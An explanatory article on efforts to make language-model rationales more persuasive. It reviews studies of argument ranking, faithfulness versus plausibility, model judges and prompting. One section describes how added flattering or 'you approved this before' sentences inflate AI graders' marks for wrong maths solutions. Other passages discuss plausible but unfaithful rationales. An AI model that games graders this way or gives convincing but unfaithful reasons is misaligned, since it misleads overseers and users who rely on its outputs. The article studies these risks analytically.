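# Making AI Rationales More Persuasive, and the Risk That They Mislead

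## What a rationale is and why anyone would want it to persuade

A rationale is a text in which a language model gives reasons for a decision or an answer. If someone asks a chatbot which of two job offers to take, it will usually choose one and add a rationale of a few sentences. Language models write rationales in ordinary prose whenever a user or developer requests reasons in the prompt (the instructions and material they give the model), and often without being asked.

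Rationales are one of several ways to explain a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls them natural language explanations and discusses them alongside highlights, which mark the input words that counted most towards the output, and chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Unlike highlights, which can only point to words in the input, rationales can bring in anything, which helps to make them easy to read but also makes them hard to check.

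People who build recommendation tools have a reason to want convincing rationales. They can easily get them by changing the prompt or by having the model criticise and rewrite its own text, but neither method checks whether the decision being explained is right.

### One choice, three rationales

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) tests nine language models on pairwise argument ranking, in which a model chooses the better of two arguments that take the same side on a topic. In one example, both arguments oppose mandatory flu vaccination. Argument 1 is that the state ought not to intervene in people's bodily autonomy, whatever harm to society follows, and that forced vaccination is a crude invasion of the body. Argument 2 is that people whom the state forces into a system they distrust, often irrationally, may come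 to distrust conventional medicine as a whole. The model in this example chose Argument 1.

The prompt instructs the model to recommend one of two arguments against mandatory flu vaccination, disregarding its own opinion on the topic. A person preparing for a debate might want this kind of help. The model must also give "convincing reasoning" for its choice, with the decision first and the reasoning after it. Since a language model produces text from left to right, it has already written its choice when it starts writing the reasons.

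Elaraby and colleagues print three rationales for choosing Argument 1. One is just the statement that "argument 1 is more convincing than argument 2". It is grammatical but only restates the decision, and they class it as invalid. Another repeats almost word for word Argument 1's closing claim that vaccination by force is a crude invasion and so should not happen. This gives a reason to oppose the mandate but not to prefer Argument 1 to Argument 2, and they class it as repetitive.

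The rationale that they accept as valid describes Argument 1 as resting on a clear ethical principle that applies consistently across situations, a claim found in neither argument. It then describes Argument 2's worry about consequences as valid but less persuasive than the principle. The study's term for this explanation of why the rejected argument lost is "contrast".

A reader who thinks health policy should be decided by its consequences would still pick Argument 2, and a model could write an equally fluent rationale for that choice. The valid rationale asserts, without showing, that a consistent principle outweighs a loss of trust in medicine.

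Many tasks have a ground truth, a correct answer against which researchers can score a decision. Examples include adding numbers and checking whether a regulator has licensed a given drug. For pairwise argument ranking, researchers have only the majority view of annotators, the people they ask which of two arguments is better. Elaraby and colleagues accept that these labels remain subjective even where the annotators agree. A model that disagrees with the majority may therefore not have made a mistake.

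### Accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility and persuasiveness

Accuracy can mean the correctness of the model's decision, of the statements in the rationale, or of the reader's final judgement. These can differ within a single exchange. For example, true statements can support a wrong decision, which a well-informed reader may then reject.

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale describes what produced the model's decision, and plausibility is how reasonable it sounds to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and noted that some writers said "persuasiveness" where others said "plausibility".

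Persuasiveness is how far a rationale moves its reader to accept the decision it supports. A reader can find a rationale entirely reasonable without changing her mind. Researchers measure persuasiveness by asking people to rate or compare rationales, by having a model judge (a language model that stands in for the human raters) do the same, or by observing what readers do. Only the last method directly shows whether readers change their minds, and even then the rationale may not be the cause. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of explanations in recommender systems, points out that people also respond to the merits of the recommended item itself.

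Any one of the four properties can occur without the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers geography questions by picking whichever city is mentioned first. A user asks which is farther north, New York or Rome, and the model picks New York. This is wrong because Rome is at about 42 degrees north and New York is just under 41.

The rationale "New York has much colder winters than Rome" is only plausible. The statement is true and the inference sounds sensible, but the model used the shortcut to reach its answer, and a user with an atlas open won't be persuaded. The rationale "the question names New York first" is faithful, but nobody would think it a good reason or accept the answer because of it. Half a page of irrelevant surveying formulas could be persuasive without being plausible. The user can't follow them, so the rationale hardly sounds reasonable to him, but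 he accepts the answer because he assumes that so much mathematics must have something behind it. A decision can also be accurate when its rationale has none of these qualities. If the question names Rome first, the model picks Rome, which is right, and offers the rationale that Rome is the older city. That reason is a bad one, played no part in the choice, and convinces no one.

Turning the question round is a simple version of how researchers test for faithfulness. In a common test that Sun describes, researchers change the input, for instance by inserting a word, and look for cases where this changes the model's answer. A faithful explanation should then mention the inserted word. The rationale about cold winters would fail this kind of test, but a user who sees only one question and one answer can't know that. Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation,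 because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

They illustrate the stakes with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can also explain faithfully how it reached a wrong prediction. That is less alarming, because the reader has at least a chance of spotting where the model went wrong.

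There is some reason to expect language models to lean towards plausible explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) conjecture in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards a model for replies people prefer, may work against faithful explanation. This makes sense because the people who compare replies see the text and not the computation behind it.

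A reader may not need a faithful rationale to decide well. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system reached its output, but users will find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted commas, so they will trust the right outputs more than the wrong ones and do better at their task. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users in this way.

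If plausibility helps readers only because it tends to go with correctness, then a technique that makes the rationales for both right and wrong decisions more convincing may remove the difference readers were using to tell those decisions apart.

### Why persuasion seemed a reasonable aim

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or people to follow, used explanations to win acceptance long before language models could write them. *Who Also Likes It?* (Wang, Ester and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm for explanations of the form "A and B also like the item". The algorithm selects which users to name so that the explanation is as persuasive as possible, meaning that more people would try the item. Elaraby and colleagues cite this work and, by analogy, define a persuasive rationale as one that convincingly justifies the model's recommendation of one argument over another.

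The other reason is that the task is subjective. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that most earlier research on rationales dealt with questions that have a factual answer, which a model should reach whether or not it explains itself. Researchers could then test whether the rationale helped people reach that answer. A subjective task has no ground truth to test against. Comparing the rationale with one written by a person doesn't solve the problem, because people differ in their reasons as well as their labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators read the same post differently according to their backgrounds and values, and a single reference explanation would reduce several legitimate views to one.

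A debater who receives only the verdict "Argument 1" can't look up whether it is correct, and has little reason to act on it. If the verdict comes with a rationale, she can see what the choice is supposed to be based on. Elaraby and colleagues argue that persuasive rationales would make such recommendations more useful in debate assistance tools, and that they can add transparency by making recommendations more acceptable to users. This argument has some merit, since a sound recommendation does no good if everyone ignores it, and a rationale like the repetitive one about flu vaccination doesn't help a user choose between the arguments.

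Acceptance was never recommender researchers' only aim. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney contributed a paper called *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* to the workshop *Beyond Personalization* in January 2005. *Do Social Explanations Work?* uses the same distinction, in which promotion means pushing the recommended item and satisfaction means helping users judge more accurately how good the item is for them. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff later named seven qualities that a good explanation can increase. Two of them are persuasiveness, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines as the power to change a user's beliefs or behaviour, and effectiveness, which it defines as the power to help users towards their own aims. No single method of explanation serves all seven best, according to *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), so a designer has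 to decide which aim matters for the system at hand.

The analogy with recommender systems is also weak in one respect, which is that debaters get less feedback than viewers. Someone persuaded by an explanation to watch a bad film finds out by watching it, but a debater persuaded to use the weaker of two arguments may never learn that the other would have served her better, since she can't hold the same debate twice. The lack of a ground truth was supposed to be the reason for wanting persuasive rationales, but it also means that readers misled by one have little to correct them.

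Elaraby and colleagues also warn that someone could use persuasive rationales adversarially to promote biased or nonfactual arguments, and they call for safeguards against such misuse. Their warning leaves out a case that is probably more common, in which nobody means any harm, but the model is wrong and has been prompted, as always, to give convincing reasons.

The important measure in that case is reliance, which is how often a user follows the model's decision, and especially overreliance, which is following the decision when it is wrong. A more persuasive rationale raises reliance more or less by definition, but whether the user gains depends on which decisions she comes to accept. If a model is right on 80 questions out of 100, a user who always follows it gets 80 right. That may well be better than she would do alone, but she also repeats all 20 of the model's errors. If the rationales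 had allowed her to catch half of those errors without making her doubt any of the right answers, she would have scored 90. Rationales that are equally persuasive in all 100 cases keep her at 80, and may leave her more confident about the 20 she got wrong. Experiments therefore need to test how making a rationale more convincing affects the reader's judgement.

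## How the persuasiveness of a rationale is measured

Making rationales more persuasive requires a way to tell which of two rationales persuades more. Elaraby and colleagues asked people to compare about two hundred pairs of rationales and had GPT-4 compare several thousand. Both methods measure something narrower than what people usually mean by "persuasive."

### Nine models and 174 argument pairs

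The nine models all date from 2023. Five belong to Meta's Llama 2 family: a small and a medium model, each in a base and a chat version, and the large Llama2-70B-chat. A base model has only learnt to continue text, while a chat model has also been trained to follow instructions. Two are Vicuna models of the same small and medium sizes, and the last two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

The arguments came from two IBM collections. In one, annotators had already marked the better argument in each pair, and Elaraby and colleagues drew 400 pairs from it, spread evenly over 20 topics. In the other, each argument has a quality score between 0 and 1. They built 1,534 pairs from it by matching arguments that took the same side of a topic and differed in length by at most 20%.

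Each model chose a winner for every pair and gave its reasons. To compare the rationales fairly, the researchers then kept only the pairs on which all nine models had chosen the annotated winner, which left 30 of the 400 and 144 of the 1,534. Otherwise, a reader comparing a rationale for Argument 1 with one for Argument 2 might prefer the first simply because she likes Argument 1.

Nine rationales for the same choice form 36 pairs, so the set of 30 argument pairs gave 1,080 comparisons and the set of 144 gave 5,184. The researchers randomly picked 360 comparisons from the smaller set for people to judge, then dropped those that included an invalid or repetitive rationale, which left 204. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, voted on whether one rationale in each comparison was more persuasive than the other, less persuasive or equally persuasive.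 They also had to explain each vote in a sentence or two, to make them think about it. The two base models produced so many unusable rationales that the ranking covers only the other seven models.

Earlier work gives some support for asking people to compare texts instead of marking each one out of ten. Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019), in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, found that models learnt to rank passages from the Bing search engine by convincingness better from comparisons than from a score for each passage. Two people who would give the same text a 6 and an 8 may still agree that it is more convincing than another.

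### How far the workers agreed

Three people who vote at random will sometimes agree, so a plain percentage of agreement makes raters look better than they are. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Elaraby and colleagues report, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the raters never disagree and 0 if they disagree as often as they would if their votes were shuffled. The workers' alpha was 0.56, so they disagreed 44% as often as they would by chance. For example, if two shuffled votes would differ 60% of the time, two real votes differed about 26% of the time.

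Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the statistic is named, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, 0.56 is low. But his rule fits tasks where a disagreement means somebody made a mistake, and here two careful workers may find different reasons convincing. The study's other figures support this interpretation. Alpha was 0.82 when workers judged whether a rationale explained why the rejected argument lost, which is closer to a matter of fact. In a trial run on persuasiveness, workers agreed perfectly about five pairs of rationales that differed greatly in length and detail, but alpha was only 0.55 for five pairs of comparable length.

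Expertise doesn't obviously help people judge which argument is more persuasive. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) reports a similar task in which two law graduates chose which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on 100 of 180 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance.

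### From votes to ranks

A rationale earns 1 point for each rival that it beats and half a point for each tie. Written out, the score of rationale *i* is

s(i) = (number of rivals it beats) + 0.5 × (number of rivals it ties with)

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, each explain the same choice. A, B and D all beat C. A also beats B, and D ties with both A and B.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Score | Rank |
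|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores add up to 6, one point for each of the six comparisons. The most persuasive rationale gets the highest rank number. The researchers rank the models for every argument pair and then average each model's ranks. If D came first and A second on another argument pair, both would have an average rank of 3.5.

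Turning scores into ranks loses information. C lost every comparison and finished a point and a half behind B, while D finished only half a point behind A, but both gaps become a difference of one rank. Contradictions also don't show up in the scores. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has 1 point, as if all three had tied. Potash and colleagues found that filtering noisy crowd votes for consistency, by looking for such circles, worked better than filtering by confidence in each vote.

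For the model judge, Elaraby and colleagues gave GPT-4 each pair of rationales twice, in both orders, because a model judge may favour whichever text comes first. If its two verdicts conflicted, they counted a tie. These are the average ranks:

| Model | People, 204 comparisons | GPT-4, same comparisons | GPT-4, all 1,080 | GPT-4, larger set of 5,184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-chat | 7.00 | 6.18 | 6.57 | 6.29 |
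| GPT-4 | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.92 | 5.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.18 | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.08 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.36 | 3.72 | 4.67 | 4.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.63 | 4.18 | 4.39 | 3.75 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 3.14 | 3.42 | 3.85 | 4.15 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 2.28 | 2.14 | 3.42 | 3.75 |

Llama2-70B-chat, which anyone could download, came first in every column, ahead of the commercial models. On the comparisons that people had also judged, GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as people did, except that it put GPT-3.5-turbo above itself and Vicuna-7B above Vicuna-13B. The researchers take this to mean that GPT-4 can tell rationales apart when the difference is large but may disagree with people when it is small. That seems fair, although the agreement is between two rankings of seven models, each averaged over many votes. A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still produce the right ranking if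 its mistakes cancel out.

The order of the average ranks is more trustworthy than their exact values. The study reports an average of 7.00 with a standard deviation of 1.09. If 7 is the top rank, a model can average 7.00 only by coming first every time, so the standard deviation should be zero. The ranks 1 to 7 also average 4, but the seven human figures average about 4.5. Perhaps the study used a different scale from the one it describes, or its method of handling ties raised the ranks.

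### Newer models and other methods

All of these models are long out of date, so the ranking doesn't show which model to use now. The closest thing to a repetition is in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness, including the rationale task, and ran them all on one set of fifteen models. The models range from Mistral-7B, released in 2023, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

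They made two important changes to the method. First, they assign the model one of the two arguments instead of letting it choose, so every model defends the same choice and they don't have to discard any pairs. The drawback is that the model now gives reasons for a decision it didn't make. Second, a model judge, with no people involved, compares each rationale with a fixed one written by GPT-4 instead of comparing the fifteen models with each other. The score is the share of wins.

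The main result is that the tests ranked the models quite differently. The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank the models identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.25 across the eight tests that gave stable scores. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The rankings differ partly because some models refuse some of the tasks, mostly those that call for manipulation, and a refusal scores zero. The tests that ask for honest argument, as the rationale task does, agreed moderately with one another. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score is informative about little beyond its own setting. On that view, Llama2-70B-chat's skill at explaining why one debating point beats another is not evidence that it would have been good at other kinds of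 persuasion, such as selling insurance.

### What the filter removed

Elaraby and colleagues kept only the argument pairs on which every model agreed with the annotators, discarding 1,760 of 1,934 pairs, about 91%. On each discarded pair, at least one model had chosen the argument the annotators had not chosen and given its reasons. The filter therefore removed every rationale for a wrong decision, in so far as a subjective task has wrong decisions. A user at risk of overreliance would be reading this kind of rationale, and the ranking does not measure how persuasive such rationales are.

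The surviving pairs may also have been the easy ones, where almost any defence of the winner sounds good. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the larger set, Llama2-70B-chat, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo ranked in the same order whether the two arguments were close in quality or far apart. But that comparison also includes only decisions that matched the annotators' labels.

There is evidence from factual tasks that leaving out rationales for wrong answers matters. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (2024), crowd workers found model-written rationales more convincing than those written by other crowd workers. In a separate study, experts' trust in the rationales fell when they saw rationales for both right and wrong predictions. A set of rationales can therefore be rated as convincing and still lose readers' trust when rationales for wrong answers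 are included.

### Model judges

Researchers use model judges because people are expensive. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost of having three people check whether one rationale is grounded at about $0.60, compared with $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra. Judging persuasiveness is a different task, but these prices give a rough idea of the gap. At those rates, human judges for the 5,184 comparisons in the larger argument set would cost about $3,100, and a model would cost under $200 even if it judged every pair twice.

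GPT-4 judged its own rationales along with those of other models, but the figures don't show that it favoured its own. On the comparisons that people also judged, GPT-4's rationales had an average rank of 5.72 whether GPT-4 or people did the judging. GPT-3.5-turbo's average rank rose the most, from 5.18 with human judges to 6.00 with GPT-4. Both models come from OpenAI, so GPT-4 may have favoured prose that resembled its own, but with 204 comparisons the rise could easily be chance.

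A more serious problem is that models and people may respond to different things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark a reply with a delta if it changes their mind. Each pair contained one reply with a delta and one without, both to the same post. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

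The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Replies that brought in material from outside the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. People also responded to confident wording, but it had no reliable effect on the models. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so agreement among several model judges is a weak check on their accuracy.

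These numbers probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A delta records one person's reaction, and a reply that failed with that person might have worked on someone else, so other people might not have predicted the deltas well either. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a better result with the same kind of label. Its model judge gave graded scores to real human debates, and the scores separated the replies that had shifted someone's view from the rest well. The use of graded scores may explain some of the difference, because a judge that answers "yes, persuaded" far too readily will do badly at yes-or-no verdicts even if it gives better replies higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made that kind of mistake in the forum study. In 38% of all its judgements, it accepted a reply that had changed nobody's view.

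In the legal study, the two graduates and the model judges all ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's lowest, but neither graduate did.

### When persuasive wording fools the judge

Persuasive language can also sway model judges on tasks where it should not affect the score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to maths problems from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Fourteen models marked each solution from 0 to 5, then marked it again after the researchers added a persuasive sentence without changing the mathematics. The researchers tried seven kinds of sentence, including one that flattered the marker, one that said an expert had checked the work, and one, which they call "consistency", that claimed the marker had approved similar reasoning before.

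The consistency sentence inflated scores the most, raising them in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark in the detailed results for four of the judges. The largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's average mark on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. The average rise for each of the seven techniques was much smaller, between 0.9% and 3.6%, and these averages count only the cases in which the score went up. GPT-4o raised its marks in only 14 of 42 cases and lowered them in the other 28. Combining two techniques raised scores more than using one, by up to 10.6% for one judge. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. All fourteen models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

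Comparing two texts instead of scoring one didn't solve the problem. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, as judge, one set of solutions won 36% of its comparisons in its original form and 42% after the researchers added the consistency sentence. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. As in the argument-ranking study, the judge compared each pair in both orders, which guards against a preference for the first text but not against a preference for flattery.

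The researchers also tried telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This weakened some techniques, including consistency, but had little effect on others, such as appeals to the writer's effort. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the judge brought the persuasive sentence into its reasoning. They ran these two tests on one judge and one benchmark, so the result shows only that such instructions can't be relied on. It still raises a concern about the method of Elaraby and colleagues, whose instructions to GPT-4 ended by asking it to think step by step before deciding.

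The maths experiment applies only partly to rationales, because persuasive wording should not affect a mark for correctness but should affect a judgement of persuasiveness. The experiment is still relevant because some wording works on a model for reasons that have little to do with human readers. Someone choosing between two debating points would find "You have approved this kind of reasoning before" strange, and it would probably put her off. A developer who keeps whichever rationales a model judge prefers may therefore end up with text that is good at persuading model judges but not necessarily people. The judge's preference also does not show that the reasoning is sound, since Hwang and colleagues could raise the marks for wrong mathematics without changing the mathematics.

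### Rating a text, changing one's mind and following advice

Human ratings, however reliable, don't measure whether a rationale persuades users to accept the model's choice, a question Elaraby and colleagues leave to future work. The Mechanical Turk workers compared two defences of the same choice, so a worker could vote for the better defence while still thinking that the model had chosen the weaker argument.

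Average rank is also only a relative measure. A rationale can rank above its rivals even if no reader found any of them persuasive, and its rank depends on which rivals are included. When the researchers later added two more sets of rationales to the 1,080-comparison contest, GPT-4's average rank went from 5.92 to 7.21, though its rationales had not changed.

Researchers can measure a change of mind by asking readers for their opinion before and after reading. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does this for political messages. In one comparison, the models moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.136 points on the study's scale, while real campaign advertisements moved them by an estimated 0.059. Unlike a rank, this kind of measure would be zero if no one's opinion changed, and it allows a comparison with persuasion by people.

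Ratings of persuasiveness often track changes of mind, but imperfectly. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a position and, in some conversations, adapted to signals from their bodies. Participants rated how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 7 and gave their attitude before and after it. When they didn't know about the adaptation, it raised the rating by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). It also moved their attitudes further towards the chatbot's side, by 0.57, but that interval (0.06 to 1.07) only just excludes no effect. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank.

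*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses both kinds of measure on rationales. To choose a model, four annotators picked the most believable of several rationales, and GPT-4o won. They said the choice was hard because the rationales were so alike. In the main study, people rated how plausible an answer to a commonsense question was, with and without GPT-4o's reasons for it, against it or both. The rationales shifted these ratings. This second measure is much closer to persuasion than a vote on which text is better, because people rate the answer rather than the rationale.

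A reader may find an answer more plausible and still not choose it, or choose it without believing it because she is in a hurry and the model is usually right. Plausibility is therefore different from reliance. To observe reliance, researchers have to give people a decision to make and see what they choose, and include a comparison group that sees the model's decision without the rationale. Suppose three groups of 100 debaters choose between the two flu-vaccination arguments. In the group that chooses unaided, 40 pick Argument 1. In the group told that a model recommends it, 55 do, and in the group that sees both the recommendation and a rationale, 65 do. The recommendation alone then accounts for 15 more people choosing Argument 1, and the rationale for another 10. If Argument 1 was the worse choice, those 10 are worse off for having read the rationale.

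## Raising persuasiveness through the prompt

The simplest way to get a more persuasive rationale is to ask for one. Elaraby and colleagues had already asked every model for "convincing reasoning", but the results were very uneven. To write a better instruction, they needed to learn what persuaded readers.

### What the persuasive rationales had in common

They examined each rationale's length in words, contrast and novelty. To measure contrast, Mechanical Turk workers answered yes or no to whether the rationale pointed out key weaknesses in the rejected argument. The instructions gave an example with two arguments against banning gambling: a ban would push gamblers into illegal gambling, and most people don't get addicted. A rationale for choosing the first counts as contrastive if it includes the criticism that the second "only focuses on individual behaviors", but not if it just praises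 the first for considering the consequences of a ban. This test is easy to pass, since half a sentence of criticism is enough and the criticism doesn't have to be fair.

A rationale is novel if it adds information or a point of view that neither argument states, like the consistent principle in the flu-vaccination rationale. The researchers also checked whether rationales picked out the main points of the chosen argument, but most models did this, so it couldn't help explain why some rationales ranked above others.

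Workers who had passed a qualification test agreed much less about novelty (alpha 0.31) than about contrast (0.82). When the researchers gave the same rationales to workers who hadn't taken the test, alpha fell to 0.17 for contrast and 0.18 for novelty. So people can recognise contrast reliably once they have learnt what counts, but novelty is hard to identify even with practice.

The researchers then trained a random forest to predict a rationale's persuasiveness rank from the three features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree predicts by checking a series of simple conditions, such as whether the rationale contains contrast and whether it is longer than 60 words.

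To see how much each feature contributed, they used SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which splits the credit for a prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each one moves the prediction. Suppose the average rationale has a rank of 4, and the forest predicts 6 for a long rationale with contrast, 5.5 from the contrast alone, and 5 from the length alone.

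| Order of adding the features | Credit to contrast | Credit to length |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, then length | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Length, then contrast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two averages add up to 2, which is the whole difference between this rationale and an average one. In the real data, contrast had the most influence on the forest's predictions, followed by length and then novelty.

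The researchers sorted the rationales into a more persuasive and a less persuasive group. Contrast and novelty were both significantly more common in the more persuasive group. Because long rationales have more room for both, the researchers also compared only rationales whose lengths were within 20% of each other. The difference in contrast remained significant, but the difference in novelty did not. Novelty may have looked persuasive only because long rationales tend to contain more of it.

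I would be more careful about novelty than about contrast here, if one may put it as a bet.

Workers often disagreed about novelty, so its labels are noisy and predict less than accurate labels would. Matching for length also leaves fewer rationales to compare, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

Llama2-70B-chat's rationales consistently contained contrast and GPT-4's mostly did, while most of the other models' rationales had none. Those two models also placed first and second with human judges, so the result for contrast may be due to other qualities of their writing. Neither the forest nor the length matching can rule that out.

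Still, there is good reason to expect contrast to matter when someone has to choose between two options. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, rationales in favour of an answer raised people's average rating of its plausibility, and rationales against it lowered the rating. A contrastive rationale can make the chosen argument seem more plausible and its rival less so. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites a 2019 survey by Miller, who concluded from social science that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

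Joshi and colleagues found in 2023 that contrast made little difference to how useful rationales were to people. Elaraby and colleagues cite this finding but suggest that their own task is different, because weakening one argument makes the choice of the other easier to accept. Contrast could therefore make a rationale more persuasive without helping the reader choose well.

*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar method to belief change. A language model rated messages on features from psychological experiments, and a random forest was then trained to predict whether each message would change someone's belief. Belief change is closer to persuasion than a rank among rival texts, but the feature ratings come from a model instead of people.

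### Two sentences for and two against

Elaraby and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt, which asks for two sentences justifying the chosen argument and "2 sentences stating your reasoning for not choosing the other argument". They tried it on Llama2-7B-chat, which seldom contrasted the two arguments without being asked.

GPT-4 compared the new rationales with the originals, those of the six other chat models and a set that Llama2-7B-chat had refined itself. It ranked the nine sets from 1 to 9, with higher numbers being better. The original rationales averaged 4.31, the self-refined ones 5.15 and the new ones 6.65. The prompt moved the model from eighth place to fourth, ahead of both Vicuna models but behind GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-70B-chat.

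The standard deviations were large, at 2.86 for the original rationales and 2.97 for the prompted ones. If a set were equally likely to finish in any of the nine places, its standard deviation would be about 2.6. The prompted rationales varied more than that, so they must often have finished near the top or the bottom. A developer who uses the prompt can expect rationales to rank better on average, but not to be persuasive every time.

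The gain is probably not just chance. With 30 argument pairs, the difference of 2.34 is about three times its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of ranks as independent. But only GPT-4 judged the new rationales. It had earlier agreed with people on the order of seven different models, which is weak evidence that people would also prefer one model's prompted rationales to its original ones.

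The prompt also changes two things at once, because it adds criticism and its four sentences are usually longer than what the model wrote before. The researchers didn't test four sentences praising the chosen argument, or one short sentence of contrast. Either would have helped show whether GPT-4 was responding to the contrast or the extra detail.

### The autonomous-cars example

Elaraby and colleagues give one example of a rationale before and after the new prompt. The topic is "We should promote autonomous cars", and both arguments are in favour. Argument 1 is that research into these cars will produce breakthroughs in sensors, machine vision and related technology that benefit other fields. Argument 2 is that autonomous vehicles, especially trucks, will be safer, and that relatively few people will lose their jobs because trucking, contrary to some claims, is not the most common job in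 America. It includes a link to a supporting news article.

Llama2-7B-chat chose Argument 1. Its original rationale, a single sentence of 42 words, was that Argument 1 is more convincing because it points to benefits across many fields "rather than simply focusing on the safety benefits". This describes both arguments fairly, though it leaves out the point about jobs. It also contains some contrast by the standard of the gambling example.

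The prompted rationale is four sentences and 76 words long. It opens by saying that Argument 2 "mentions potential job losses in the trucking industry" and that the benefits of autonomous cars far outweigh this drawback. It then repeats Argument 1's point about breakthroughs, adds that autonomous vehicles "will be safer, including trucks", and concludes that Argument 1 is more compelling.

The researchers present the example to show that the content changes when the prompt specifies how to build a persuasive rationale. They don't comment on two errors that a reader can find by checking the rationale against the arguments. Argument 2 mentions job losses to play them down, but the rationale treats it as a warning about them. The rationale also uses Argument 2's point about safety to support Argument 1. Someone who read only the rationale would think that Argument 2 was about unemployment and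 that Argument 1 was partly about road safety.

The rationale also strays from the question of which argument makes the better case for promoting autonomous cars. It weighs the cars' benefits against their drawbacks, which is a way to decide whether to promote them, but both arguments already support doing so. The model didn't follow the instruction exactly either, since only one of the rationale's four sentences deals with the rejected argument.

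One example can't show how often this happens, and Llama2-7B-chat is a small model from 2023. Newer models would probably read Argument 2 correctly. But the instruction makes this type of mistake more likely, because it requires two sentences of criticism whether or not the rejected argument has two weaknesses worth mentioning. In this case, a debater would have learnt more about the two arguments from the original rationale.

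### Changing what a rationale says

A prompt can control a rationale's content, such as whether it includes contrast or evidence; its form, such as its length and number of sentences; and its tone, such as how confident or emotional it sounds. The two-plus-two instruction sets both content and form. An experiment that holds some of these features constant can show more clearly what persuades people.

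Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran such an experiment with 529 people, who chose either an instant coffee or a hotel. Each participant stated preferences and received four recommendations that matched those preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation of at most 50 words for every item.

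The researchers varied only what the explanations said about the environment. One group read nothing about it. Another read a statement of the environmental attribute without praise or explanation. For the third group, the researchers prompted the model to emphasize the attribute's benefit, and for the fourth, to present the attribute by describing what most people in the same situation do.

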